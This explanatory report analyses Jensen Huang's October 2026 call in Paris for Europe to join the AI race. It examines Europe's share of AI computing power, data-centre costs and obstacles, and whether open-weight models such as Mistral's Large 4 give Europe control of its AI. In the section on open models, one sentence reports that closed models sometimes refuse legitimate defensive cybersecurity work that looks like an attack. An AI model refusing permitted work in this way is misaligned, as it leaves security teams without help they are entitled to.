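# Jensen Huang's October 2026 call in Paris for Europe to join the AI race

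## What Huang said in Paris on 13 October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the US chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Paris that "Europe needs to get in the race" on artificial intelligence (AI). He also said that Nvidia would announce $2 billion of new European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion over the past year. The audience was made up of hand-picked leaders of French technology companies and government representatives, according to FrenchWeb's *Jensen Huang en tournée en Europe* (2026). They met in the evening on the sidelines of Nvidia's "Build-a-Claw" event, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA*.

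Nvidia designs the chips and software that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use to build their AI (McHugh, 2026, *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector and offers tools*). Investors valued the company at about $5.7 trillion that October. By comparison, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines and Europe's most valuable listed company, was worth about $700 billion in July (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week*).

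Presidents and chancellors make time for Huang partly because of Nvidia's size, but also because governments want its chips and Nvidia wants governments as customers. Emmanuel Macron made time for him the same day. FrenchWeb cites two earlier deals. In May 2025 Nvidia and HUMAIN, a subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced up to 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure over five years, with 18,000 Nvidia chips in the first phase. In October 2025 Nvidia announced a plan with South Korea for more than 260,000 chips, with the government, Samsung and Hyundai among the partners. Both were plans for future deliveries, and in both Huang tied Nvidia's products to something the country already wanted, which was a more diverse economy in Saudi Arabia and manufacturing strength in South Korea. For Europe the corresponding themes are sovereignty and industrial competitiveness.

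Nvidia also had a more immediate reason to look for new buyers. *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026) points out that the "neoclouds", firms that borrow heavily to buy Nvidia's chips and then rent out access to them, looked financially shaky that autumn. Orders from governments could replace some of the demand Nvidia might lose from these firms.

The tour began in Paris and continued to London and Stockholm, then Berlin, where Nvidia held its GTC conference from 20 to 22 October. Huang gave the keynote there on the 21st, at the time announced in *From Earth to Orbit, France's Ecosystem Delivers Agentic Computing at Scale* (Ives, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (KSL, 2026), a Reuters report, also lists Dublin as a stop.

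Huang had made a similar appeal in Paris in June 2025. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted him as saying "Europe needs to move into AI quickly", and Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to build first industrial AI cloud in Germany* (2025) reported a promise to increase European computing capacity tenfold within two years.

### Huang's words and the reporters' words

Reporters paraphrased most of Huang's argument in Paris. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* and Dina directly quote only his sentence about the race. French and Chinese reports include a few more direct quotations, in translation. Dina credits Bloomberg for the investment figures, and the Chinese accounts are so similar to the English ones that they may well draw on Bloomberg too. Agreement between these accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

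Huang opened by claiming that AI can drive economic growth and that developers can build it safely. Hürriyet Daily News and the fuller Chinese account by 鲍 in *英伟达黄仁勋欧洲行* both paraphrase this claim, and both add that Huang rejected calls to slow AI down. Those calls had grown with worries about AI systems acting outside human control and about data centres' energy use. Neither account gives a growth figure or reports Huang explaining what developing AI "safely" would involve.

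Huang's claim that Europe is behind is supported by direct quotations, above all the sentence about the race. FrenchWeb also quotes "C'est le début de l'IA en Europe" ("This is the beginning of AI in Europe"). In Lecourrier.vn's *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d'IA* (2026), a text from the news agency AFP, Huang speaks of launching the AI revolution in Europe. These remarks sound more cheerful than the one about the race, but they also imply that Europe started late, because they describe AI as only beginning there in late 2026. Huang gave no figure for the gap in his reported remarks in Paris. McHugh, writing from Berlin a week later, says Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has 75%.

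Hürriyet Daily News paraphrases Huang as saying that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, could help Europe narrow the gap with the United States. Dina, also paraphrasing him, reports that such models cost less to run and that users can customise them for their own languages and sovereignty. 鲍 quotes nearly the same remark about languages and sovereignty directly, in Chinese. Huang therefore very probably linked open models to sovereignty explicitly, though his exact English wording is uncertain.

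Huang's Paris remarks on robotics are the least documented. A short Chinese item, 第一财经's *英伟达将宣布20亿美元欧洲AI新投资* (2026), says that he stressed robotics alongside open models and technological sovereignty. 鲍 connects one of the day's investments, in the robotics start-up Genesis AI, with Huang's earlier forecast that "physical AI" (Nvidia's term for AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles) will be the company's next huge market. Hürriyet Daily News and Lecourrier.vn mention robots only to explain what Genesis AI does. Huang's argument that European engineering gives the continent an edge in robotics comes from his Berlin keynote of 21 October, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the Paris speech.

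Huang named four French start-ups that would receive investment (Doctolib, Genesis AI, Pigment and Entalpic) but didn't give amounts. Reports differ on the total. Hürriyet Daily News, Dina and both Chinese accounts say Nvidia would announce $2 billion of deals within a week. Lecourrier.vn reports that Huang told journalists Nvidia had invested at least $8 billion and intended to spend another $2 billion "this year". Both accounts can be true, since a company may announce a deal in October and pay for it in December, but announcing deals is an easier promise to keep than spending the money. Basu, linking to Le Monde's report of 14 October, adds that during the same visit Huang joked, whisky glass in hand, that he was "the biggest VC [venture capitalist] in Europe".

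### What a hospital software firm would need

Huang told the journalists in Paris that Nvidia had invested in "every layer" of AI infrastructure. He often describes AI in layers. At Davos in January 2026, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026), he described AI as a stack of five layers. From bottom to top, they are energy, chips and computing, cloud services, AI models, and applications.

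A hypothetical French firm that makes hospital software might want to add an AI assistant that reads a patient's file and drafts the discharge letter for the doctor to correct. The firm knows hospitals and works in the top layer, but it has to buy, rent or download everything in the layers below.

The core of the assistant is a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns input text into output text. Training sets those numbers. Software feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Inference means running the finished model, as when a doctor opens a file and the weights process it to produce a draft. Most training happens once per model, while inference continues for as long as the hospital keeps the assistant, and its cost grows with every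 doctor who uses it.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally developed for drawing images that performs thousands of these multiplications at once. Most large AI models train and run on GPUs, and Nvidia sells most of them. Compute is the capacity available for this work. It is measured in chips, operations per second or electrical power, which is why the Saudi deal included figures for both megawatts and GPUs. An AI data centre, which Nvidia calls an "AI factory", is a building full of GPUs with the power supply and cooling they need.

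The firm now has to get a model from somewhere, and it has roughly three ways to do so.

It can pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Then it needs no GPUs of its own. But it usually sends the text of each patient file to computers that the supplier runs or rents, and the supplier sets the price and can withdraw the model.

A company can train a model from scratch, but the hardware required makes this unfeasible for a hospital software firm. The French developer Mistral AI trained its model Large 4 on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs in European data centres, Dina reports.

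The firm can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and adapt. (Huang and many reporters say "open-source", which strictly also requires the developer to release the training code and information about the data.) Mistral set 27 October as the date for publishing the weights of Large 4. The firm could train such a model a little further on French clinical notes so that it handles the abbreviations doctors use, and run it in a data centre in France so that no patient file leaves the country. The result may be good enough for writing discharge letters, but help with a puzzling diagnosis might require a frontier model.

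The firm has saved the cost of the original training, but it still has to pay for inference. Large 4 has about a trillion weights, which at one byte each take up about a terabyte. No single GPU has that much memory, so even one copy of the model occupies several GPUs before any doctor uses it. Dina says open weights make the model cheaper but leave the hardware bill where it was, "which is with Nvidia".

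Sovereign AI is Nvidia's name for the larger ambition behind the third route. As Basu explains it, each country would control its own data centres, data and models, and would not have to rely on the large American or Chinese technology companies. Nvidia applies the word "sovereign" broadly. Ives uses it for Twake.ai, a set of office tools for more than 2,500 French public bodies that runs on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open models, and for a platform that lets banks run AI services inside their own systems. The hospital firm's assistant would also count as sovereign by that usage, even though an American company designed the GPUs it runs on.

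Doctolib, the French medical booking platform in which Nvidia is investing, is close to a real version of the example. It is developing a health assistant for patients and others for medical staff. Its head, Stanislas Niox-Château, told reporters that it would use Nvidia's chips, computing power and open software, and described the goal as a sovereign AI that Doctolib trains on its own data and controls itself, according to Lecourrier.vn. Niox-Château thus treats sovereignty as control over the model and the data, which is compatible with using a foreign chip supplier. Under a stricter definition, sovereignty would also depend on what happens to Doctolib if the supplier raises its prices or Washington restricts exports.

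### The argument in numbered form

Huang's claims in Paris are not enough to support his advice. Someone can accept that AI raises growth and still want Europe to go slowly, so the case for urgency depends on his claim about safety. The growth claim also does not show that Europe has to build AI rather than buy it. Huang addressed this in Berlin on 21 October, when he told the audience that "you don't want to just be consuming the AI", according to KSL.

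Huang's argument also depends on Europe being able to get enough compute. Neither Hürriyet Daily News nor Dina reports him discussing a shortage in Paris, though by the Berlin keynote he was calling new data centres sorely needed, in McHugh's paraphrase. His argument further depends on Europe keeping control of what it builds if it takes Nvidia's money and chips. Huang has an obvious interest in that being true, and if it is false, his appeal to sovereignty counts against accepting the offer.

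With those steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI drives economic growth, and regions that produce AI gain more than regions that only consume it.
2. Developers can make AI safe without slowing down.
3. Europe is behind the United States, but it can obtain the compute it needs to catch up.
4. Open-weight models let Europe narrow the gap at lower cost and shape AI to its own languages and needs.
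5. Robotics gives Europe an opening in which its existing industry counts in its favour.
6. Nvidia's investments and products help Europe do all this without taking away its control over the result.

Conclusion: Europe should enter the AI race now, at full speed, with Nvidia as investor and supplier.

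## How much computing power Europe lacks and what adding it would take

McHugh, reporting from Berlin for the Associated Press (AP), wrote that Europe has about 5% of the world's computing power and the United States 75%. Both figures need to be traced to a source. The version ABC News published, *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026), gives no source for the 5% and links the 75% to an older AP story about Amazon's data centres.

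Both numbers probably originated with Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 500 GPU clusters (groups of GPUs wired together to work on one job). Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' combined performance and China had 15%. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, printed those two shares in February 2026 beside "< 5%" for the European Union (EU), and credited Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

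The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) measures shares of computing power in operations per second, not chips or electrical power. By July 2025 the clusters on record could perform 1,401 quintillion operations a second in the United States, 359 in China, 85 in the EU and 197 everywhere else, which gives the EU 4.1% and the United States 69%. The database covers public and private machines and assigns each cluster to the country where it stands, whoever owns it. The EU figure excludes Britain, Norway and Switzerland, although AP wrote "Europe".

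These shares are rough because the clusters on record make up only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Counting one unlisted EU site with about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs would have raised the EU's share by a percentage point, though counting unlisted American sites would have lowered it. The figures were also well over a year old when AP printed them.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, gives a newer estimate. It covers the whole continent, measures compute in gigawatts of power, and draws on a list of AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It also puts Europe's share at roughly 5% for 2026, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts had reported for early 2025. The list draws partly on Epoch AI's clusters, so the two estimates are not fully independent. The forecast's own numbers could also imply a lower share. It projects about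 2 gigawatts in Europe by the end of 2026 and estimates about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of the year, growing around 2.2-fold annually. If that growth rate applies to gigawatts, the world total would reach 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be 3%.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a separate October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves 18% for all other countries, including those in Europe, so 5% seems about right for Europe, give or take a couple of points.

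### The promise of a tenfold rise

In June 2025, Huang promised a tenfold rise in European computing power within two years, along with a cloud platform for Mistral and help with data centres in seven countries, according to *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push*, an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. Caulfield also mentions an industrial AI cloud in Germany in *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe’s AI Boom*.

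A tenfold rise in Europe's compute over two years would not lift its share of the world's total from 5% to anywhere near 50%, because everyone else is building too. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which Europe has 5, and the world's stock doubles every year. After two years Europe would have 50 of the world's 400 units, or 12.5%. In general, Europe's new share would be 5% × 10 / g², where g is the factor by which the world's stock grows each year.

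Doubling is slow compared with recent estimates of growth in compute capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a 2.6-fold rise over one year in a November 2026 analysis. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a faster average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush for GPUs after ChatGPT's release.

| Yearly growth of the world's stock | World's stock after two years | Europe's share after a tenfold rise |
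| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (round number) | 4.0 times | 12.5% |
| 2.2 (Europe 2031) | 4.8 times | 10.3% |
| 2.6 (Epoch AI) | 6.8 times | 7.4% |
| 3.3 (Stanford HAI) | 10.9 times | 4.6% |

The break-even rate for growth in the world's compute is the square root of ten, about 3.16. If it grows faster than that, Europe can multiply its own compute by ten and still end up with a smaller share. At the most recent measured rate, keeping the promise in full would raise Europe's share from 5% to between 7% and 8%.

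The promise isn't due until June 2027, but Europe seems to be behind schedule. Growing tenfold at a steady rate would have required a 4.6-fold rise by October 2026, sixteen months in. If Europe had kept its 5% share while world capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, its capacity would have risen about 3.6-fold. Europe 2031's figures suggest a smaller rise, from about 1.5 gigawatts at the start of 2026 (5% of 30) to about 2 at the end of the year, an increase of a third. Newer chips do more work per watt, so operations per second have grown faster than that, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

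Announced projects don't close the gap by the deadline either. The Federal Reserve's table of planned clusters, which reflects what was public in mid-2025, shows the EU's total rising from 85 quintillion operations a second to 258 by the end of 2026 and 278 by the end of 2027, a little over three times the starting point. The total then rises to 2,578 by the end of 2028. Four French sites that Epoch AI lists for that year, one planned by Fluidstack and three by Sesterce, account for the whole increase. Under these plans, the EU would therefore reach a tenfold rise about a year and a half late, and that rise depends on two companies in one country.

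### What is running and what is planned

Most of the AI computing capacity planned for Europe has not been built. *Europe 2031* projects almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 if companies and governments build most of what they have announced, ten times what it expects to be running at the end of 2026.

The largest public plan is the EU's for "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centres that would lower Europe's dependence on American firms. The EU announced four of them in February 2025 at a cost of $20 billion, according to a June 2025 Reuters report carried by CTV News. In July 2026, *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) still described Brussels as rolling them out, so they count as announced capacity. The EU's AI Continent Action Plan aims more broadly to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Invezz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes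 big call on Europe*. That works out at 17 to 25% growth a year. The target covers all data centres, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.6-fold growth in AI compute, but meeting it won't raise Europe's share of AI compute unless AI takes up most of the new capacity.

The EU also has a network of public supercomputers used for scientific research. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, considered the network's nine machines unfit for training general-purpose AI models, partly because they had no more than a few thousand Nvidia GPUs. A single Meta centre reportedly had 600,000. Newer public machines are meant to suit AI better. In April 2026, the EU's supercomputing body signed the contract for one of them, the Mimer AI Factory's supercomputer at Linköping University in Sweden (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

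Among private projects, Mistral's platform was to have 18,000 Nvidia GPUs in its first phase and expand to several sites in 2026. Mistral used 4,000 GPUs to train Large 4, so at least that many were working in Europe by October 2026. Epoch AI lists Mistral as the user of Fluidstack's French campus, a one-gigawatt site with about 500,000 chips, planned for 2028.

Sferical One, the supercomputer that Huang helped to launch on his October tour, was already running. Evertiq's *Svenska industrijättar lanserar Sferical One, en gemensam AI-superdator* (2026) reports that it consists of 16 of Nvidia's DGX GB300 systems and has been in operation since late summer. Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026) reported Huang's visit to Stockholm on 15 October. The machine's five owners, AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments, pool the cost so that none has to build its own.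 AstraZeneca uses it to look for new drugs, for instance, while Ericsson works on models for telecoms networks.

Sferical One, in Sweden, is useful to its owners but tiny by the standards of the race Huang described. Datacenter Forum (2025) lists 1,152 GPUs for it, while Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, was planned to hold 550,000 of the same generation. If we scale down Epoch AI's power estimate for Colossus 2, Sferical One would draw a little over 3 megawatts, which is too little for Europe 2031's list to include it.

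### What $2 billion would buy

An AI data centre's cost depends mostly on how much power it needs, so a cost per gigawatt gives a quick estimate of how much compute a sum of money would buy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected from past machines that the leading one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* puts the cost of such a machine at $200 billion, which works out to about $22 billion per gigawatt.

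At that price, the $2 billion that Huang promised in Paris would buy 90 megawatts, less than 5% of the 2 gigawatts that Europe should have by the end of 2026. A projection for 2030 is an unreliable guide to prices in 2026, but other figures don't give a larger result. Epoch AI's entry for a planned Oracle cluster lists $6.6 billion of hardware for 262 megawatts, or $25 billion per gigawatt, excluding the building. At that rate, $2 billion would buy 80 megawatts.

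Most of the money was not for data centres. The four start-ups that Huang named in Paris develop software, robots and materials. They will use compute, and may pay for some of it with Nvidia's money, but investing in a medical booking platform doesn't add computing capacity. The $2 billion is better read as an investment in European customers for compute than as a contribution to Europe's supply of it.

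At the same price, the EU's $20 billion for gigafactories would pay for about 0.9 gigawatts. Europe 2031 describes a more ambitious path in which Europe reaches 15% of the world's compute by 2031, still well short of its roughly 25% share of the world economy. That would take some 56 gigawatts instead of 21, and the extra 35 would cost around $770 billion at that price.

### What holds building back

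The first obstacle is connecting to the grid. A data centre of 100 megawatts or more needs a high-capacity line and enough generation behind it, and parts of Europe have neither. The Netherlands is so short of grid capacity that it has banned data centres drawing more than 70 megawatts in most of the country, according to Silicon Continent. The 90 megawatts that Huang's $2 billion could buy would exceed that limit if built on one site. Other places have more room. Europe 2031 points to old industrial areas in Germany and Poland, some of which still have gigawatt-scale grid connections.

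Huang raised this problem at Davos in January 2026, where he said Europeans had to "get serious about increasing" their energy supply, according to Invezz. Invezz also reports that European data centres of all kinds were expected to add only 750 megawatts in 2026. Colossus 2 alone was planned to draw about twice that.

Businesses pay between 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in Finland and 25 cents in Cyprus, according to Silicon Continent, and Invezz puts Europe's energy costs at nearly double those of the United States. A one-gigawatt site running at full power for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about €700 million at the Finnish price and €2.2 billion at the Cypriot one. The site itself costs about $22 billion, or $4.4 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. High electricity prices are therefore a good reason to build in Finland rather than Cyprus,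 but a weaker reason to avoid Europe altogether, especially since a GPU sitting idle while it waits for a grid connection costs its owner nearly as much as one that is running.

Permit delays are harder to quantify because they tend to overlap with delays over power, as in the Dutch ban. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Europe 2031 forecasts that if Europe decided in 2026 to build much more, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031. Governments can shorten the wait. Emmanuel Macron, for example, promised support for construction in France and a gigawatt of nuclear power for the largest data centre. Environmental objections can lengthen it. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*, reports that Greenpeace protesters brought such objections into Huang's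 Berlin keynote.

Someone would also have to pay for the new computing power. In June 2025 Pascal Brier, chief innovation officer of the French consultancy Capgemini, told Reuters that the big American cloud companies were spending $10 billion to $15 billion a quarter on infrastructure. "Who in Europe can afford that exactly?" he asked. Mistral had by then raised just over $1 billion in total. In August 2026 Epoch AI used the case of Anthropic to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. But Anthropic has enough revenue to borrow against, and a European company without such revenue would need a government, a foreign investor or a very large customer to back the loan.

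Customers are the last limit, and perhaps the least appreciated. On the figures above, a one-gigawatt site has to bring in more than $5 billion a year to cover its equipment and electricity, before staff or profit. There is plenty of demand for AI in Europe. Macron's office said in June 2025 that the continent had less than 5% of the world's computing power but consumed 20%. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst said in Berlin that "the big bottleneck is compute". Neither remark shows whether European customers would move their spending to European sites. Brier said that companies using Mistral's models mostly use them alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A new data centre in France would have to win business from its customers' existing suppliers, or host those suppliers itself.

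In Berlin on 21 October, Huang offered his own answer to the shortage, a ready-made computing centre that arrives in a box like a shipping container. He said it would cut the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days. AP calls it the "Vera Rubin DSK Pod". "DSK" is probably an error for "DSX", since NVIDIA uses the name Vera Rubin DSX for its standard AI data centre design, which covers the computers, network, power and cooling equipment.

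If the pod works as Huang described, it removes much of the on-site work of installing and testing thousands of parts that have to work together. This would help most where a site already has power and permission to build, such as a disused factory with a large grid connection. Saving a few months of assembly matters much less where the wait for power takes years. The pod also doesn't provide a grid connection, make electricity cheaper or bring in customers, and the buyer still has to find the money.

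### The case for renting instead

All of this assumes that Europe should have the compute on its own soil. A company can rent a GPU in Texas over the internet, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. Europe could leave data centre construction to countries with cheaper power and deeper capital markets, and focus on using AI well. The Nordic countries have taken a similar approach to AI models. The World Economic Forum (2025), drawing on work by the think tank ECIPE, reports that they recognised they could not compete on scale and concentrated on innovating with existing models instead of creating their own. It counts them among Europe's top performers in AI.

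For many users this seems right. A hospital software firm gains little from using a data centre in its own country if the law allows patient files to leave the country and the price is good. Even within Europe, there is a case for concentrating data centres in the few places that suit them rather than giving every country its own.

The usual reply is that someone who rents can lose access, because the owner needs the GPUs for its own models or because a government tells the owner to stop. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would "think twice" about cutting off a continent that had a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is plausible, but the argument is much stronger for compute that Europeans own than for compute that is only located in Europe. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.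 If they build the new European sites, Europe's share will rise, but European firms will still be renting. Europe would also still rely on Nvidia for the chips, whoever owned the sites.

Europe could also combine renting and building. According to Europe 2031, most of Europe's AI compute today is in the Nordic countries, which chose not to compete on models. Sferical One fits this pattern, since its owners share a machine small enough for them to fill and plan to adapt Nvidia's existing open models on it. Europe could reasonably build that kind of capacity for work that companies can't send abroad, such as Saab's defence projects, and rent the rest. This would be much cheaper than the race Huang called for in Paris, and it would leave the training of frontier models mostly to others.

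## Whether open models would give Europe control of its AI

Whether Europe builds or rents its compute, it also has to choose which models to run. In Paris on 13 October 2026, Huang recommended open models. According to Hürriyet Daily News and Dina, he gave four reasons: they cost less to run, users can adapt them to their own languages and local needs, they serve sovereignty, and they can help Europe narrow the gap with the United States. Each could be true without the others. For example, a firm might have complete control of a model that costs more and works less well than one it rents from OpenAI.

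### What a firm can do with downloaded weights

Suppose the hospital software firm from the earlier example uses a closed model through an American company's online service. If the firm downloaded an open-weight model instead, it could do four things it can't do now.

A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patient files stay in-house and nobody else can limit how many requests it makes.

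It can also retrain the model, for instance on letters that doctors have corrected, and keep the new weights. Some American suppliers let customers retrain closed models too, but the retrained models stay on the suppliers' computers.

Huang's claim about adaptation rests on this ability, and it is the most secure of the four. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official EU language (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*). That doesn't make the model as good in Maltese as in French, because there is far less Maltese text to train on. But a hospital in Malta could train the model further on its own text without asking Mistral. With a closed OpenAI model, it would have to wait for OpenAI to make the improvements.

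Inspection is more limited, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and see what the model will do. But the firm can test the model as often as it likes, record what happens inside it, and know that the version it tested in March is the one running in June. A company that runs a model online can change the model, or the filters around it, at any time. Franzen reports that Mistral uses this argument to sell to cybersecurity teams, because closed models sometimes refuse legitimate defensive work that looks like an attack. The weights don't come with a list of the texts used to train the model, so the firm has to rely on what the developer says about them.

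Finally, the firm can keep the model if the supplier withdraws it. The file will still work if Mistral goes bankrupt or changes its prices, although the firm will get no improvements. But the firm also needs permission to use the file. Franzen reported in early October that Mistral planned to release Large 4 under its own licence, which could forbid some uses.

### What Large 4 needs underneath it

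Large 4 is the best European test of Huang's advice. Mistral trained it from scratch in two months on its 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, using about 10 megawatts, according to Stanciuc's *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026). At $22 billion per gigawatt, the price used earlier, a 10-megawatt site would cost about $220 million. Spread over the equipment's five-year life, that comes to about $7 million for two months, plus €1 million to €4 million for electricity at European prices. This estimate leaves out staff, failed experiments and the later training by trial and error, but it suggests that a European company can afford to train a large open-weight model.

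Mistral had published the weights by 29 October, when Stanciuc reported the release in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The model uses only 52 billion of its trillion weights at a time, which reduces the computation needed for each word, but the GPUs running it still have to hold all the weights in memory. Mistral therefore also offers a compressed version that stores each weight less precisely and runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs.

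So the firm needs at least four GPUs, somewhere to put them, electricity, and staff to keep the system running. It also needs chip software, which turns the model's multiplications into instructions a GPU can carry out. The table shows who controls each layer when the firm uses an American online service and when it runs Large 4 itself.

| Layer | Closed model through a US online service | Large 4 on the firm's own machines |
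| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The US company, which can change or withdraw them | The firm has its own copy, subject to Mistral's licence |
| Training data | The US company | Mistral for the original training, the firm for any retraining |
| Data centre | The US company or its landlord | The firm |
| Electricity | The US company's power supplier | The firm's power supplier and the local grid operator |
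| Chips | The US company or its landlord | The firm owns its GPUs, but has to go to Nvidia for more |
| Chip software | The US company and the chip's designer | Nvidia |

A European firm that downloads an open model's weights controls the model. If it also buys the machines to run it, it controls the GPUs and the building that houses them. If it instead rents space on an American company's servers in Frankfurt, it controls little beyond the weights. Huang's claim about sovereignty therefore depends on whose machines the firm uses to run the model.

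### Whether open models cost less to run

If the firm ran Large 4 on four GPUs of its own, they would draw about 10 kilowatts, based on the figure of about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU at Mistral's training site. At $22 a watt, they would cost $220,000 to buy and house, or $44,000 a year over five years. Electricity would cost €7,000 a year in Finland and €22,000 in Cyprus. The total would be between $50,000 and $70,000 a year, excluding staff.

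Online services charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If a patient's file contains 10,000 tokens and the discharge letter 1,000, each letter costs 3 cents, 2 for reading and 1 for writing. For $60,000, the firm could generate 2 million letters a year, or about 5,500 a day.

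Below that volume, the closed model is cheaper. A firm that serves many hospitals might exceed it, but a single hospital would fall far short of it. The cost of staff and a spare machine would raise the break-even point. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer would lower it, because the online service charges for those tokens too. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, the firm would break even at about 2,700 letters a day.

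The firm could also pay another company to run an open-weight model for it. Prices for this service give Huang's claim some support. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.2. At those prices, the letter would cost just under 2 cents. In *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis put the model's cost at about 46 cents per test task, the lowest of any model at its level.

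The most capable open-weight models are no cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol. In late October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index and Kimi scored 46. Closed models can also be run at cheaper settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at maximum effort but $0.98 at low effort, where it scored 35. No model whose weights were available at the time scored above 32.

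Huang's claim about cost therefore holds for firms with a lot of routine work and for those that can use a mid-range model. It isn't true of open models in general. Cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses to finish a job. Mistral reports that Large 4 matches GLM-5.3 on a set of coding tasks with 47% fewer tokens, which could save more money than a lower price per token.

### How far open models trail

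Artificial Analysis' index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. The company published a new version on 27 October 2026, two weeks after Huang spoke in Paris.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, US | Closed | 55 |
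| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Open from early November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 32 |
| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral, France | Open from late October | 25 |

Large 4's score of 25 comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote from a report by another French site, ActuIA. The 13-point drop is plausible, since the same article says that twelve open-weight models lost between 12 and 16 points under the new version. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Large 4 scored 38 on the old version, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China but lower than open-weight models from four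 Chinese companies.

The drop came from a change to the index. The models themselves hadn't changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests, so 60% of the index now uses questions or answers that developers can't see. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old index and 12 behind on the new one. The old index probably understated the gap. Open-weight models may have done well on the old tests partly because their developers had trained on similar questions, or the new tests may require more of what these models do badly, particularly scientific work, where the gap is widest.

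Large 4 has also improved since its preview. Mistral trained it for another three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, rose from 28% to 41%. That test makes up a tenth of the index, so the gain would add only 1.3 points to the overall score. Large 4 may have improved on other tests too.

Based on such results, Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. The evidence for this was already mixed. Mistral's own chart for FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a software project would accept the model's changes, shows Large 4 at 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. Artificial Analysis, using a different setup, measured the DeepSeek model at 28%. About a week after Mistral's release, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Artificial Analysis had measured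 that model at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than any closed model it tested.

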